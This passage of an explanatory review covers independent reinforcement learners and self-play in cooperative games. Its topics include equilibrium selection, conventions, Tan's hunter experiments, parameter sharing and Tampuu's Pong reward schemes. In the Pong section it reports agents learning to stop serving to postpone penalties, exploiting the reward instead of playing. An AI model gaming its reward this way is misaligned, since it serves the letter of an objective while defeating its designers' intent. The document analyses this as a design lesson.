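# Self-play among independent learners in cooperative games: history, convergence and conventions

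## Independent learners, self-play and cooperative games

Independent learners are reinforcement learning agents that share an environment but each learn only the value of their own actions, treating the other agents as part of the environment. Self-play is training in which all of an agent's partners are copies of itself or other learners in the same training run. Combining the two is the simplest way to obtain a team of cooperating agents. The designer runs a single-agent learning algorithm for every member of the team and rewards them all for the team's result. Researchers have done this since the early 1990s. The method requires no model of the other agents and no communication between them. However, it does not determine which of several ways of cooperating the agents will settle on, or ensure that any of them could cooperate with a partner from outside the training run.

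### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its task is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that brings the most reward over time. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one estimate (a Q-value) for each action in each state. After taking action *a* in state *s*, the agent corrects the matching entry:

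Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions b available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

In a game with one state and no future rewards to consider, the Q-learning rule simplifies to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ]. Suppose the estimate for an action is 4, the learning rate α is 0.1, and the action brings a reward r of 10. The new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 4.6. A reward of 0 would have lowered it to 3.6. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that, for a single agent in a fixed environment with finitely many states, the estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate falls slowly enough.

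An agent needs to explore to try every action, since if it always took the action with the highest estimate, it might never discover a better one. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent takes a random action with probability ε and its best estimated action otherwise. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) started ε at 1.0, so their agents acted at random at first, and lowered it to 0.05 over a million time steps. Boltzmann exploration instead gives each action a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/T), where Q(a) is the action's estimate and T is called the temperature. With estimates of 6 and 4, the agent chooses the better action 55% of the time at a temperature of 10, and 88% of the time at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature during training gradually moves the agent from exploring to using what it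 has learned.

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the policy's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network, so that actions followed by higher reward become more likely. An independent learner can use either family of methods, because both need only its own observations, actions and rewards.

### Joint actions and equilibria

When several agents act at once, the reward depends on their joint action, the combination of actions they take at that step. In a common-payoff game, every agent receives the same reward. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) begins with about the smallest such game that still poses a problem. Agents A and B each choose between two actions, and both receive 10 if their choices match and 0 otherwise.

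| | B plays b0 | B plays b1 |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays a0** | 10 | 0 |
| **A plays a1** | 0 | 10 |

A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no single agent gains by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. In reinforcement learning terms, Garrido-Merchán (2026) writes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that one more step of policy improvement for any single agent changes nothing. Both matches in the table are equilibria, because either agent switching alone would reduce the reward from 10 to 0. In a third equilibrium, both agents choose by tossing a fair coin. Each of A's actions then earns 5 on average, so A gains nothing by changing its policy, and the same holds for B.

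The coin-tossing pair is an inferior equilibrium, meaning that another equilibrium of the same game gives every agent a higher payoff. In a common-payoff game, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium because no other joint policy gives any agent a higher payoff, but other equilibria can be worse. Knowing that training reached an equilibrium therefore doesn't tell us whether the score is 5 or 10. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point with a game of partly conflicting interests, where one agent's equilibrium payoff can be 0.67 or 2.

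### Independent and joint-action learners

Claus and Boutilier distinguished two ways of applying Q-learning to such games. An independent learner records only its own action and the reward. In the matching game agent A keeps two numbers, one for a0 and one for a1. A joint-action learner also observes what its partner did. It keeps four numbers, one for each cell of the table, together with a count of how often B has chosen each action. To value its own action it averages over what it expects B to do:

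EV(a) = Σ Q(a, b) × Pr(b)

where the sum runs over B's actions. If B has played b0 in seven rounds out of ten, and A has learned the payoffs, a0 is worth 7 to A and a1 is worth 3.

An independent learner facing the same partner arrives at much the same figures without seeing B's actions, because about 70% of its tries of a0 yield 10 and the rest yield nothing. This explains why joint-action learners coordinated only somewhat better than independent learners after the same number of rounds in Claus and Boutilier's 100 trials of the matching game. A joint-action learner learns that a1 would yield 10 if B played b1, but it chooses between its own actions using only their averages over B's actions.

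Two independent learners that explore uniformly at random for ever do not learn to coordinate. Each action is matched half the time, so all the estimates settle at 5. The learners can coordinate if they favour the action that looks better. Suppose that a few lucky rounds leave A's estimate for a0 slightly ahead. A then plays a0 more often, which raises B's average payoff from b0 and so B's estimate for it. B then plays b0 more often, which raises the value of a0 for A. With Boltzmann exploration and a falling temperature, the learners coordinated quite quickly. The game favours neither match, so chance decided which one they reached, and each was the outcome in about half of the trials.

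The main argument for independent learners is that they store far fewer values than joint-action learners. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (2012), Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat gave the example of 7 agents with 6 actions each. Independent learners store 42 values per state between them, whereas a joint-action learner stores 6⁷, or 279,936. An eighth agent would add 6 values to the first figure and multiply the second by 6. A joint-action learner must also observe every other agent's actions, which Matignon and colleagues considered hard to arrange for large groups of robots relying on their own sensors.

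Garrido-Merchán stresses that an independent learner faces an ordinary single-agent problem only while the other agents' policies are fixed, and in a training run they all change at once. In the matching game, the true value of a0 to A is 10 times the probability that B plays b0. If B's learning lowers that probability from 70% to 20%, the value of a0 drops from 7 to 2, although the rules are the same. This change in an agent's rewards and transitions, caused by the other agents' learning, is called non-stationarity. It removes an assumption behind the single-agent convergence proof. The learner also cannot tell from its reward alone why a familiar action has become less rewarding. The partner may have changed its policy or may be exploring for one round, or the game itself may be random.

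### Three forms of self-play

The term self-play covers several training arrangements, and a result obtained under one need not hold under another.

In self-play, a single policy can choose the actions of all the players and learn from all of their experience. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes self-play this way, as one agent controlling both players during training. In a symmetric two-player game, the program has to present each position from the side of the player about to act. The usual method, given in the 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning*, is to write the state as a pair (x, y), with x belonging to the first player, and swap it to (y, x) before the policy picks the second player's action.

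Independent learners train together, but each agent has its own table or network and updates it from its own experience, so the environment is the only link between them. The agents usually run the same algorithm, and in that sense each one trains with a copy of itself. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) defines self-play this broadly, as a learning algorithm interacting with copies of itself.

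Some self-play training programs periodically save the policy and use old versions as opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) includes past versions in its definition of self-play. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the team video game Dota 2, played 80% of its games against its latest parameters and 20% against older ones, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The older opponents guarded against "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to handle other strategies because it needs only a narrow set to beat its immediate predecessor.

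Early work on independent learners mostly gave each agent its own learner. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Tan trained hunters in a grid world, each with its own Q-table, and compared them with a variant in which two hunters used and updated the same policy. Tampuu and colleagues gave each paddle in the video game Pong its own Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from the screen image, and trained the two networks together. They saved both networks at regular intervals, but only for later study. Neither experiment trained agents against past versions.

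In the matching game, the arrangement affects how soon the players match. A single policy that plays both roles and always picks the first action matches itself from the first round. Two separate learners have to find a match through their rewards, and may mismatch for many rounds first.

### Why self-play earned trust in zero-sum games

Much of self-play's reputation comes from chess, Go and poker. Two-player games of this kind are zero-sum, meaning that one player wins what the other loses. The matching game becomes zero-sum if B's reward changes sign, so that A wins 10 from B when their choices match and neither wins anything when they differ. The only equilibrium is then for both to choose by tossing a fair coin. Doing so gives A an average of 5 and B an average of −5 whatever the opponent does, so neither needs to know who the opponent is or how it trained.

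That protection extends to every two-player zero-sum game, and the reason takes only a few steps. Write u(x, y) for the first player's expected reward when the players use policies x and y, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then

u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′).

The first inequality holds because the first player cannot gain by leaving x for x′. The second holds because y′, the second player's best reply to x′, minimizes u. Exchanging the two equilibria gives u(x′, y′) ≥ u(x, y′) ≥ u(x, y), so all four quantities must be equal. Every equilibrium therefore has the same value. The equilibria are also interchangeable, meaning that x from one and y′ from the other form an equilibrium with that value. Since y is the most damaging reply to x, a player using x is guaranteed at least this value against anyone. MacQueen and Wright accordingly treat two-player constant-sum games,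 which include zero-sum games, as the special case in which self-play that reaches equilibrium yields a policy fit for any later opponent.

This guarantee applies to the equilibrium, which training must still reach. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that self-play provably converges in zero-sum games with perfect information but can cycle when information is hidden, as in poker. The guarantee also depends on there being only two players. MacQueen and Wright construct a three-player game in which two players attack each other in equilibrium while the third safely reduces its defences. If both attackers target the third player instead, its equilibrium policy loses heavily.

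Under a common payoff, the argument fails at its second inequality. The second player now wants u to be large, so its best reply y′ to x′ gives u(x′, y) ≤ u(x′, y′), which reverses that inequality. In the matching game, the equilibria do not all have the same value, since two pay 10 and the coin-tossing one pays 5. They are also not interchangeable. If agent A comes from a training run that settled on a0 and b0, and agent B from a run that settled on a1 and b1, each has an optimal policy and scored 10 with its own partner, but together they play a0 and b1 and score 0. MacQueen and Wright use the same game, with a payoff of 1 for a match, to show how equilibrium policies can fail with new partners.

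Claus and Boutilier's trials indicate how often this would happen. If half the runs settle on each match, an A and a B drawn from different runs will match half the time and average 5. This score, known as the cross-play score, is no better here than the two agents would get by choosing at random, although every agent looked perfect in training.

### Two ways in which a convention can be poor

A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate, and it works only if the partner follows it too. Driving on the left is a convention, and so is playing a0 and b0. People who complain that self-play produces poor conventions conflate two different faults.

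One problem is that self-play can settle on an equilibrium with a low payoff. Suppose that a match on a1 and b1 pays 6 instead of 10. The pair is still an equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone gets 0, but learners that settle on it earn 4 points less per round than they could. Hu and colleagues point to a large literature on steering self-play towards better-paying equilibria.

The other fault, which is the subject of their own paper, is an arbitrary choice that other partners do not share. In the original matching game, every run can reach 10, but agents from different runs fail half the time when paired. Two carmakers would have the same problem if their test vehicles had each learned a flawless rule of the road, but one fleet kept left and the other right.

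Either fault can occur without the other. If every run of the altered game ended on a1 and b1, agents from different runs would share a convention and coordinate perfectly, but they would receive an inferior score of 6 each time. Where several equilibria are equally good, a learning rule that reliably finds one of them may still find different ones in separate runs. A training score of 6 reveals the first fault to anyone who knows that 10 is possible, though in a large game nobody may know the best attainable score. The training score doesn't reveal an arbitrary choice, because every partner the agent meets in training has made the same choice.

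## Deciding what the learners share: Tan's hunters and prey

Before training starts, the designer of a team has to decide what its members will share. They can learn alone, or they can share observations, experiences or a policy. In 1993 Tan, then at the research laboratories of the telephone company GTE, compared these options, using agents that learned alone as the benchmark. Tan wanted to find out whether cooperating agents would outperform the same number of independent ones, and how much communication they would need to do so.

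### The hunting task

Tan's hunters chase prey on a grid. At each time step, every hunter and prey moves one cell up, down, left or right, and the prey move at random. In the first two of Tan's three case studies, a hunter catches a prey when the two are in the same cell. A capture earns the hunter a reward and every move without one brings a penalty, so a hunter does best by catching prey quickly.

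A hunter sees a fixed number of cells in each direction, called the depth of its visual field, and observes the position of the nearest prey relative to its own. A prey two cells to the left and two cells down gives the observation (−2, −2). If no prey is in sight, the hunter receives a single default observation. A visual field of depth 2 covers 5 × 5 = 25 cells, so there are at most 26 possible observations, including the default. With four moves for each, the hunter's Q-table has 104 entries. The observation does not depend on the other hunter's position.

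Each hunter used Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration. Tan counted the steps to the first capture, which ended the trial. The training figures were measured while the hunters were still exploring. For the test figures, Tan waited until performance had stabilised and then had the hunters always take the move with the highest estimated value. Independent hunters did far better than hunters that moved at random, which left the question of how much cooperation could add.

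### Sharing observations

Tan's first case study separated seeing from learning by giving a single hunter a scout, an agent that moved at random and could not catch prey. At each step the scout sent its action and observation to the hunter. The hunter knew where the scout had started, so it could track the scout's position and work out where the prey was. For example, if the scout is 3 cells to the hunter's right and sees a prey 2 cells further right and 1 cell up, the prey is 5 cells to the right of the hunter and 1 cell up. The hunter used its own sighting when it had one and the scout's otherwise. Hunters with a scout needed fewer steps to catch prey in both training and test, and their advantage grew with the scout's range of vision.

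Scouting for each other did not always help two hunters. Tan tested three depths of vision. At the greatest depth, mutual scouts did better than independent hunters in both training and testing. At the middle depth, they did as well as independent hunters in training and better in testing. At the shortest depth, they did worse in training and no better in testing. Tan explained that a short-sighted hunter could not stay with a prey long enough for its partner to learn to catch up. The partner then had a larger table to fill but gained little useful information.

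### Sharing a policy or experience

In the second case study, each hunter again relied only on what it saw itself, but the hunters shared what they had learned. Either hunter could catch the single prey alone, so the task did not require cooperation.

In the simplest arrangement, both hunters shared a single policy, so its Q-table was updated twice per time step instead of once. In another, each hunter kept its own table, and the pair averaged their tables every 10, 50 or 200 steps. Averaging passes on what one hunter has learned about situations the other has not met, but dilutes it. If one hunter values a move at 8 and the other, having never tried it, still values it at 0, both continue with 4. Tan also had hunters exchange episodes. A hunter that caught the prey sent its partner the whole sequence of observations, actions and rewards leading to the capture, and the partner replayed it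 to update its own table.

All of these methods sped up learning, but none changed the performance the hunters eventually reached. Tan found no conclusive evidence that one was better than another. The hunters learned faster still only when they were given episodes from an expert that always took the shortest path to the prey.

It makes sense that the final results were equal, because the two hunters had the same task and observed it in the same way, so one table could hold the best policy for both. An independent hunter would eventually fill in the same entries, but only from its own experience.

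The methods differ more in what they require. A single policy suits only hunters of the same kind. In Tan's version, one hunter kept the table, and the other had to send that hunter every observation and reward, then wait for an action. Hunters that average their tables must send them whole, which requires a lot of communication if the tables are large or the exchanges frequent. The best interval between exchanges depended on how far the hunters could see. Hunters with different visual fields can still exchange episodes if the receiver can interpret them. When all the agents train in a simulator on one machine, this communication adds almost no overhead, which probably helps explain why shared policies later became so common.

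### Joint tasks

In the third case study, a prey was caught only when two hunters were in its cell or next to it. With two prey on the grid, each independent hunter learned to head straight for a prey. If both happened to chase the same one, they succeeded. Otherwise, both kept receiving the penalty. Their performance fluctuated noticeably during training, which Tan attributed to the hunters ignoring each other. A hunter's observation was the same whether its partner was beside the prey or on the far side of the grid, so it could not learn to behave differently in the two cases.

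To remedy this, Tan added the partner's relative position to what each hunter observed, which made the table much larger. At a visual depth of 2, for example, 26 possible observations of the prey combined with 26 of the partner make 676 situations, and a second partner would raise the number to 17,576. Because of the larger table, hunters that could see their partner started more slowly than the independent ones, but they soon overtook them and finished well ahead. Hunters that also exchanged their sightings of prey started even more slowly and finished best.

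Tan also tested the hunters with a single prey, where they could not choose different targets, and the independent hunters again came last. Tan inferred from this gap that hunters able to see each other had learned better ways of closing in on the prey, but found the specific patterns hard to analyse. The published curves for the joint tasks show typical runs, so the final order of the three kinds of hunter is better evidence than the exact point at which one overtook another.

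Pooling experience and adding observations therefore help with different problems. With pooled experience, a hunter more quickly learns the best policy its observations allow, while seeing its partner makes better policies possible. If a team fails because its members can't tell when a partner is in position, sharing a table will only make them reach the same poor result faster.

### Coordination with nothing shared

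A year later Sekaran and Sen (1994), in *Learning with friends and foes*, trained two agents that exchanged no information at all, and contrasted this with Tan's approach. The agents push a block across a field of 100 by 100 units, from the point (40, 0) to the point (60, 100), and should keep it on the straight line between them. At each step both agents choose a force and an angle, and the block moves according to the sum of the two forces. Neither agent knows what the other can do, or even needs to know that it exists. Each has its own Q-table and receives a reward after every push:

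reward = 50 × 1.15^(−d)

where d is the block's horizontal distance from the line. A block on the line earns 50, and a block 5 units away earns about 25.

The agents always took the action with the highest estimate, which would normally keep them from exploring. Sekaran and Sen solved this by starting every estimate at 100, more than any action could be worth. With their discount factor of 0.1, pushing perfectly forever is worth only 50 / (1 − 0.1), or about 56. An action's estimate therefore fell once an agent had tried it, and the agent moved on to untried actions. If the estimates had started at 0, the first action tried in each state would have looked better than the others, and the agents would have repeated their first path for the whole run.

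Over 100 runs, few pairs reached the goal in the first trials. They became more consistent after about 150 trials, and by about 400 they succeeded in every run. The agents had learned complementary policies, pushing at different angles so that their combined force pointed along the line. Pairs needed fewer trials than a single agent, because the block left the field over its side edges less often and there were fewer situations to learn about.

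This is consistent with Tan's results, in which independent hunters also learned well as long as they could catch prey alone. Block pushing is a joint task, but an easy one for independent learners. Both agents can see how far the block is from the line, and that distance reflects the partner's last push. Many pairs of forces have the same sum, so an agent can compensate for whatever its partner does. The reward also rises gradually as the block approaches the line, whereas a hunter waiting next to a prey receives the same penalty whether its partner is one step away or ten.

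Sekaran and Sen did find a weakness when they gave the agents opposing goals. A good action could earn little on its first try because of what the other agent happened to do, and an agent that always chooses the action with the highest estimated value might then never try it again.

### Shared policies under the name of independent learning

The word "independent" has since changed meaning. In *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments*, Lee, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley (2021) keep the usual definition of an independent learner, but they trained all their independent algorithms with a single network for all agents wherever the agents had the same kinds of observations and actions. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses one network, and trains it on a shared store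 of 100,000 past steps. These agents share both a policy and their experience, so by Tan's standards they would clearly count as cooperative.

In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) keep the older usage, reserving "independent" for policies with separate networks. They cite Tan for the practice of training one network for all agents. They ran independent PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, both with separate networks and with one shared network.

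Agents that share a network are independent in that each chooses its own action without regard to a table of joint actions, but they also learn from each other's experience. Anyone who relies on a published result about independent learners therefore needs to know whether the agents shared a network. Lee and colleagues concluded that independent algorithms can perform about as well as specialised multi-agent ones in cooperative games where the agents see everything, but their evidence comes from agents that shared a network. They thought the shared network might have helped in Pong, because it trained as both players at once. Tampuu and colleagues used separate networks, which could not benefit in this way.

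### Two agents that must act differently

Tan ended the 1993 paper by asking whether identical agents could learn to divide a job between them. Sharing a policy puts a simple limit on how well they can do this.

Take the matching game and reverse it, so that two agents receive 10 if their actions differ and 0 if they are the same. One policy controls both agents. It has no memory, and no information about which agent it is controlling. Let p be the probability that it plays a0. The agents choose separately, so the chance that the first plays a0 and the second a1 is p(1 − p), and the chance of the reverse is the same. Together,

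P(success) = 2p(1 − p) = 1/2 − 2(p − 1/2)²

The squared term can only lower the success rate, so the best choice is p = 1/2, where the agents succeed half the time. At p = 0.8 they succeed 32% of the time. A policy that always plays its highest-rated action has a p of 0 or 1 and never succeeds. This is a problem for Q-learning, because exploration is usually switched off after training. Two copies of one network with the same input will then make the same choice every round.

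Larger teams fare much worse. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an even number of agents n, split into two fixed halves, where everyone in one half must play one action and everyone in the other half must play the other. The best shared policy is again to toss a fair coin, which earns 2/2ⁿ of the best possible reward. That is 1/2 for two agents, 1/8 for four, and 1/512 for ten.

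Separate networks avoid this limit because one can learn to play a0 and the other a1. A shared network can avoid it too if each agent's input includes a label identifying that agent, usually a "one-hot" vector (all zeros except for a single one), such as (1, 0) for the first agent and (0, 1) for the second. The shared policy can then play a0 when it receives the first label and a1 when it receives the second, which succeeds every time. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves more generally that a single policy can contain an optimal policy for each agent if no two agents can ever receive the same observation. Labels ensure this by making each agent's observations distinct from the others'.

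Memory can have the same effect in a repeated game. Suppose each agent remembers its own last action and whether the pair succeeded. Both can then toss a coin to choose an action after a failure and repeat their last action after a success. The first success takes two rounds on average, and from then on the agents never fail.

Agents' ordinary observations are often enough to make them behave differently even when they share a policy. Tan's hunters could share one table and still move in different directions, because the prey lay in a different direction from each of them. Sharing a policy makes matching agents behave identically only in identical situations, so *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) overstates the effect when it warns that sharing makes them behave identically.

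### Why a label may not be enough

With a Q-table, a label undoes the sharing. Each agent has its own rows in the table, so two hunters with labels would again learn only from their own experience. In a neural network, most of the weights still serve all the agents, so what one agent learns can help the others or interfere with them. If two agents see the same thing but the first should play a0 and the second a1, each update for the first may push the shared weights in a direction that the next update for the second has to reverse.

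Tessera and colleagues examined this problem with two games for teams of 2 to 16 agents. One rewards agents for choosing distinct actions, and the other for all choosing the same action. Each game lasts several rounds, and the agents observe what everybody did in the previous round. The table gives the average reward over ten training runs, where 1 is the maximum.

| Agents | Distinct actions: separate networks | Distinct: shared | Distinct: shared with label | Same action: separate networks | Same: shared | Same: shared with label |
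|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

When all the agents should choose the same action, one shared network scores perfectly at every team size, while sixteen separate networks hardly coordinate at all. Separate networks do better when the agents should choose different actions. Two agents sharing an unlabelled network score 0.50 in that game, which is what they earn if they always choose the same action. Tossing coins would earn them 0.75 on average, since the game pays 0.5 even for a match. Adding the label raises the shared network's score but leaves it far below that of separate networks, although in principle it can represent the same policies.

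The difficulty lies in combining the label with the other inputs. In a one-round version of the game, where there are no previous actions to observe, the labelled network stayed close to the best possible score. When Tessera and colleagues hid the previous actions in the longer version, leaving the network only the label, its score rose and the updates for different agents largely stopped conflicting. These networks were very small and trained for only 10,000 steps. But in another task, in which four agents must collect different items of food, even an enlarged shared network did worse than Tessera and colleagues' own design.

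In that design, HyperMARL, a second network generates the weights of each agent's policy network from the agent's label. It matched separate networks in the food-collecting task and was competitive with a fully shared network in combat games where all agents should behave alike, but it uses more parameters. A simpler compromise is to divide the agents into groups and share a network only within each group. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) takes this approach, and tests it on agents that must each find the landmark of their own colour without being able to see what colour they are. An unlabelled shared network cannot solve this task because it lacks the necessary information, and in a labelled one the different roles interfere with one another.

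A shared network with labels can sometimes nearly match separate networks. In *MD-BED*, Hedman (2026) trained teams of agents to choose measurements that would locate two hidden sources. When Hedman rewarded three agents for the information in their combined data, a shared network with labels scored 8.43 and separate networks scored 8.45. Without labels, the shared network scored lower than separate networks at every team size. When Hedman instead rewarded each agent only for the information in its own data, adding a label to the shared network had no effect. An agent has no reason to take a different role if it gets the same reward for measuring what its partners have already measured. Hedman's combined reward belongs to a centralised training method, so the close result may not carry over to independent learners.

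### Separate or shared networks today

Recent work with specialised agents supports Tan's finding that sharing speeds up learning, but not the finding that it leaves the final result unchanged. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) trains a language model in two roles, a searcher and a generator. A shared set of trainable weights did slightly better early on, but separate sets then overtook it, and their lead kept growing as the roles became more specialised. In *CocoRNA* (2026), where several agents work on different parts of an RNA design problem, sharing a policy also lowered performance slightly. Tan's two hunters lost nothing by sharing a table because they had the same job.

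Sharing a policy may also make a team more sensitive to exploration. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cooperation between agents sharing a Deep Q-Network collapsed as they explored more. The game was a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, so agents that receive the same payoff may well be less vulnerable.

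A designer first needs to establish whether two agents that observe the same thing would ever need to act differently. Two vehicles that meet head-on in a corridor can both keep right, but two repair robots that see the same pair of broken machines should each go to a different one. If the agents never need to act differently, a shared network is the natural choice. The *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* point out that every update then draws on all the agents' experience, which makes training shorter and more stable.

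If the agents do need to differ, the guidelines suggest trying a shared network with labels first, as a strong benchmark. Given the results of Tessera and colleagues, it should be compared with separate networks before it is adopted. The comparison has to run to the end of training, since a shared network that leads early may finish behind. Agents with different kinds of observations or actions usually do better with separate networks from the start. Lee and colleagues trained the predators and prey this way in their version of the hunt.

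## Deciding what each learner is rewarded for: Tampuu's Pong and social dilemmas

The same learning algorithm can produce partners or rivals, depending on how the designer rewards the agents. Tampuu and colleagues showed this in Pong by training pairs of agents with the same networks and procedure, changing only the reward for scoring a point.

### One game, nine reward schemes

In Pong, two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. Each agent's network received the raw screen image and, on every fourth frame, chose to move up, move down, stand still or fire. After a point, the player who scored serves the ball by firing.

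The player who missed the ball always received −1. The player who scored received ρ (rho), which Tampuu and colleagues set at nine values from 1 down to −1. At ρ = 1 the game is zero-sum, as in ordinary Pong. At ρ = −1 both players lose a point whenever either misses, so Pong becomes a common-payoff game in which the pair should keep the ball in play as long as possible.

Training lasted 50 epochs of 250,000 time steps, or 12.5 million in total. Each trained pair then played ten games with exploration reduced to 1% of actions. The table gives the averages for seven of the nine schemes. The figures after ± show how much rally length varied.

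| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Time steps before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

Competitive agents often hit the ball at a steep angle, so that it bounced off the top or bottom wall and was harder to reach. Cooperative agents learned to pass it straight across the field. In some rallies both paddles moved to the upper edge and passed the ball back and forth along it almost indefinitely. Random exploratory moves disrupted play less there, because a paddle at the top can only move down, while one in the middle can move either way, and the agents corrected a random move down at the next time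 step.

### Agents that would not serve

As a side effect of the reward, the agents stopped serving when ρ was 0 or less (last column of the table). In the test games 1% of actions were random, and a quarter of those were "fire", so an agent that never chose to serve would serve by accident about once every 400 time steps. Most of the waiting times for these schemes are close to 400 steps.

Refusing to serve was a sensible response to the reward. When ρ is 0 or below, an agent can never gain a positive reward from a rally, and it cannot lose a ball that is out of play. Because the reward was based on lost balls, waiting to serve postponed the next loss as effectively as playing well. A designer who wanted long rallies would have to reward them directly, for example by rewarding both agents for each return, or have the game serve automatically.

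Serving had a negative average reward for any ρ below 1. Two equally good players each win half the points, so each receives an average of (ρ − 1)/2 per point, or −0.25 at ρ = 0.5. In the 2017 journal version of the study, Tampuu and colleagues suggest that agents with a positive ρ still served because some situations favoured them, such as when the opponent was waiting in the wrong place. As ρ fell, fewer situations would have been worth the risk, and the agents took longer to serve.

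### Almost cooperative rewards

As the reward became more cooperative, rallies shortened before they lengthened. They were shortest at ρ = 0, and at ρ = −0.5 they were still shorter than in the competitive game. Between ρ = −0.5 and ρ = −0.75, they jumped from about 6 bounces to more than 400.

For every negative ρ, the two agents do best by never losing the ball, since neither is then penalised. But an agent that expects the rally to end soon has a reason to try to score, because the scorer's penalty is smaller than the other player's by 1 + ρ. That difference is 0.5 at ρ = −0.5, 0.25 at ρ = −0.75 and zero at ρ = −1. Tampuu and colleagues argue that agents without the skill to sustain a rally may do best to compete for the smaller penalty. Agents that compete get little practice at long rallies, so they may never become skilled enough to benefit from cooperating.

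Adding a small individual bonus to a team reward can keep the learners from finding the best joint policy, even when the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

### What the Pong experiment leaves open

The average rally lengths for the most cooperative schemes are rough estimates. At ρ = −1, the spread of 542.67 is almost as large as the average, because some rallies went on almost indefinitely while others ended early. In the journal version, the fully cooperative agents reached the stable passing pattern in every game, though not in every rally. The agents at ρ = −0.75 never reached it in two of the ten games.

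All ten games for each scheme used the same trained pair, so the spread reflects variation between games rather than between training runs. It cannot be used to estimate how often a new pair, trained from scratch with the same reward, would learn to pass along the edge. The learners' own estimates are not a reliable substitute, because in the competitive game both networks predicted a future reward of about 0.5 in most situations, although the two agents' true expected rewards must add up to zero.

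The 2015 study also never paired an agent with one from another training run. The journal version did so for the competitive agents only. One of them won by an average score of 21 to 2 against a network that had trained against Pong's built-in opponent. It also played four hand-coded players that follow the ball, beating the three slower ones and losing to the quickest by 1.3 points on average. The other network lost to all four. It had learned to exploit a weakness of the built-in opponent, which did not help it against other players.

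The cooperative agents were not tested this way. Their passing pattern depends on both agents using the same edge, so a partner that had learned to use the lower edge might have disrupted it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

At values of ρ between 1 and −1, the interests of the two Pong players partly conflict. Researchers usually study such conflicts in social dilemmas, games in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all do so. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, use a simple version called the donation game. An agent that cooperates pays a cost c, and its partner receives a larger benefit b. An agent that defects pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 5 and c = 1, the payoffs to A and B are:

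| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 4, 4 | −1, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates with probability p, A receives 5p − 1 on average from cooperating and 5p from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 whatever the value of p, so an independent learner, which treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, moves towards defection. B does the same. As p falls, both actions lose value, and the two agents end up with 0 each when they could have had 4.

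Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, so a learning rule that found good equilibria more reliably would not help.

The designer can encourage independent learners to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by rewarding each agent with the sum of both payoffs. This turns it into a common-payoff game in which each agent receives 8 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Cooperating now adds 4 to an agent's reward whatever its partner does. This solution requires someone who sets the rewards of all the agents. Two companies whose agents negotiate with each other would probably not agree to it.

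### Early Q-learners in the repeated game

Repetition changes the problem if the agents can remember earlier rounds, because a partner can then respond to a defection. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. With the payoffs above and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 4 per round, a discounted total of 40. An agent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

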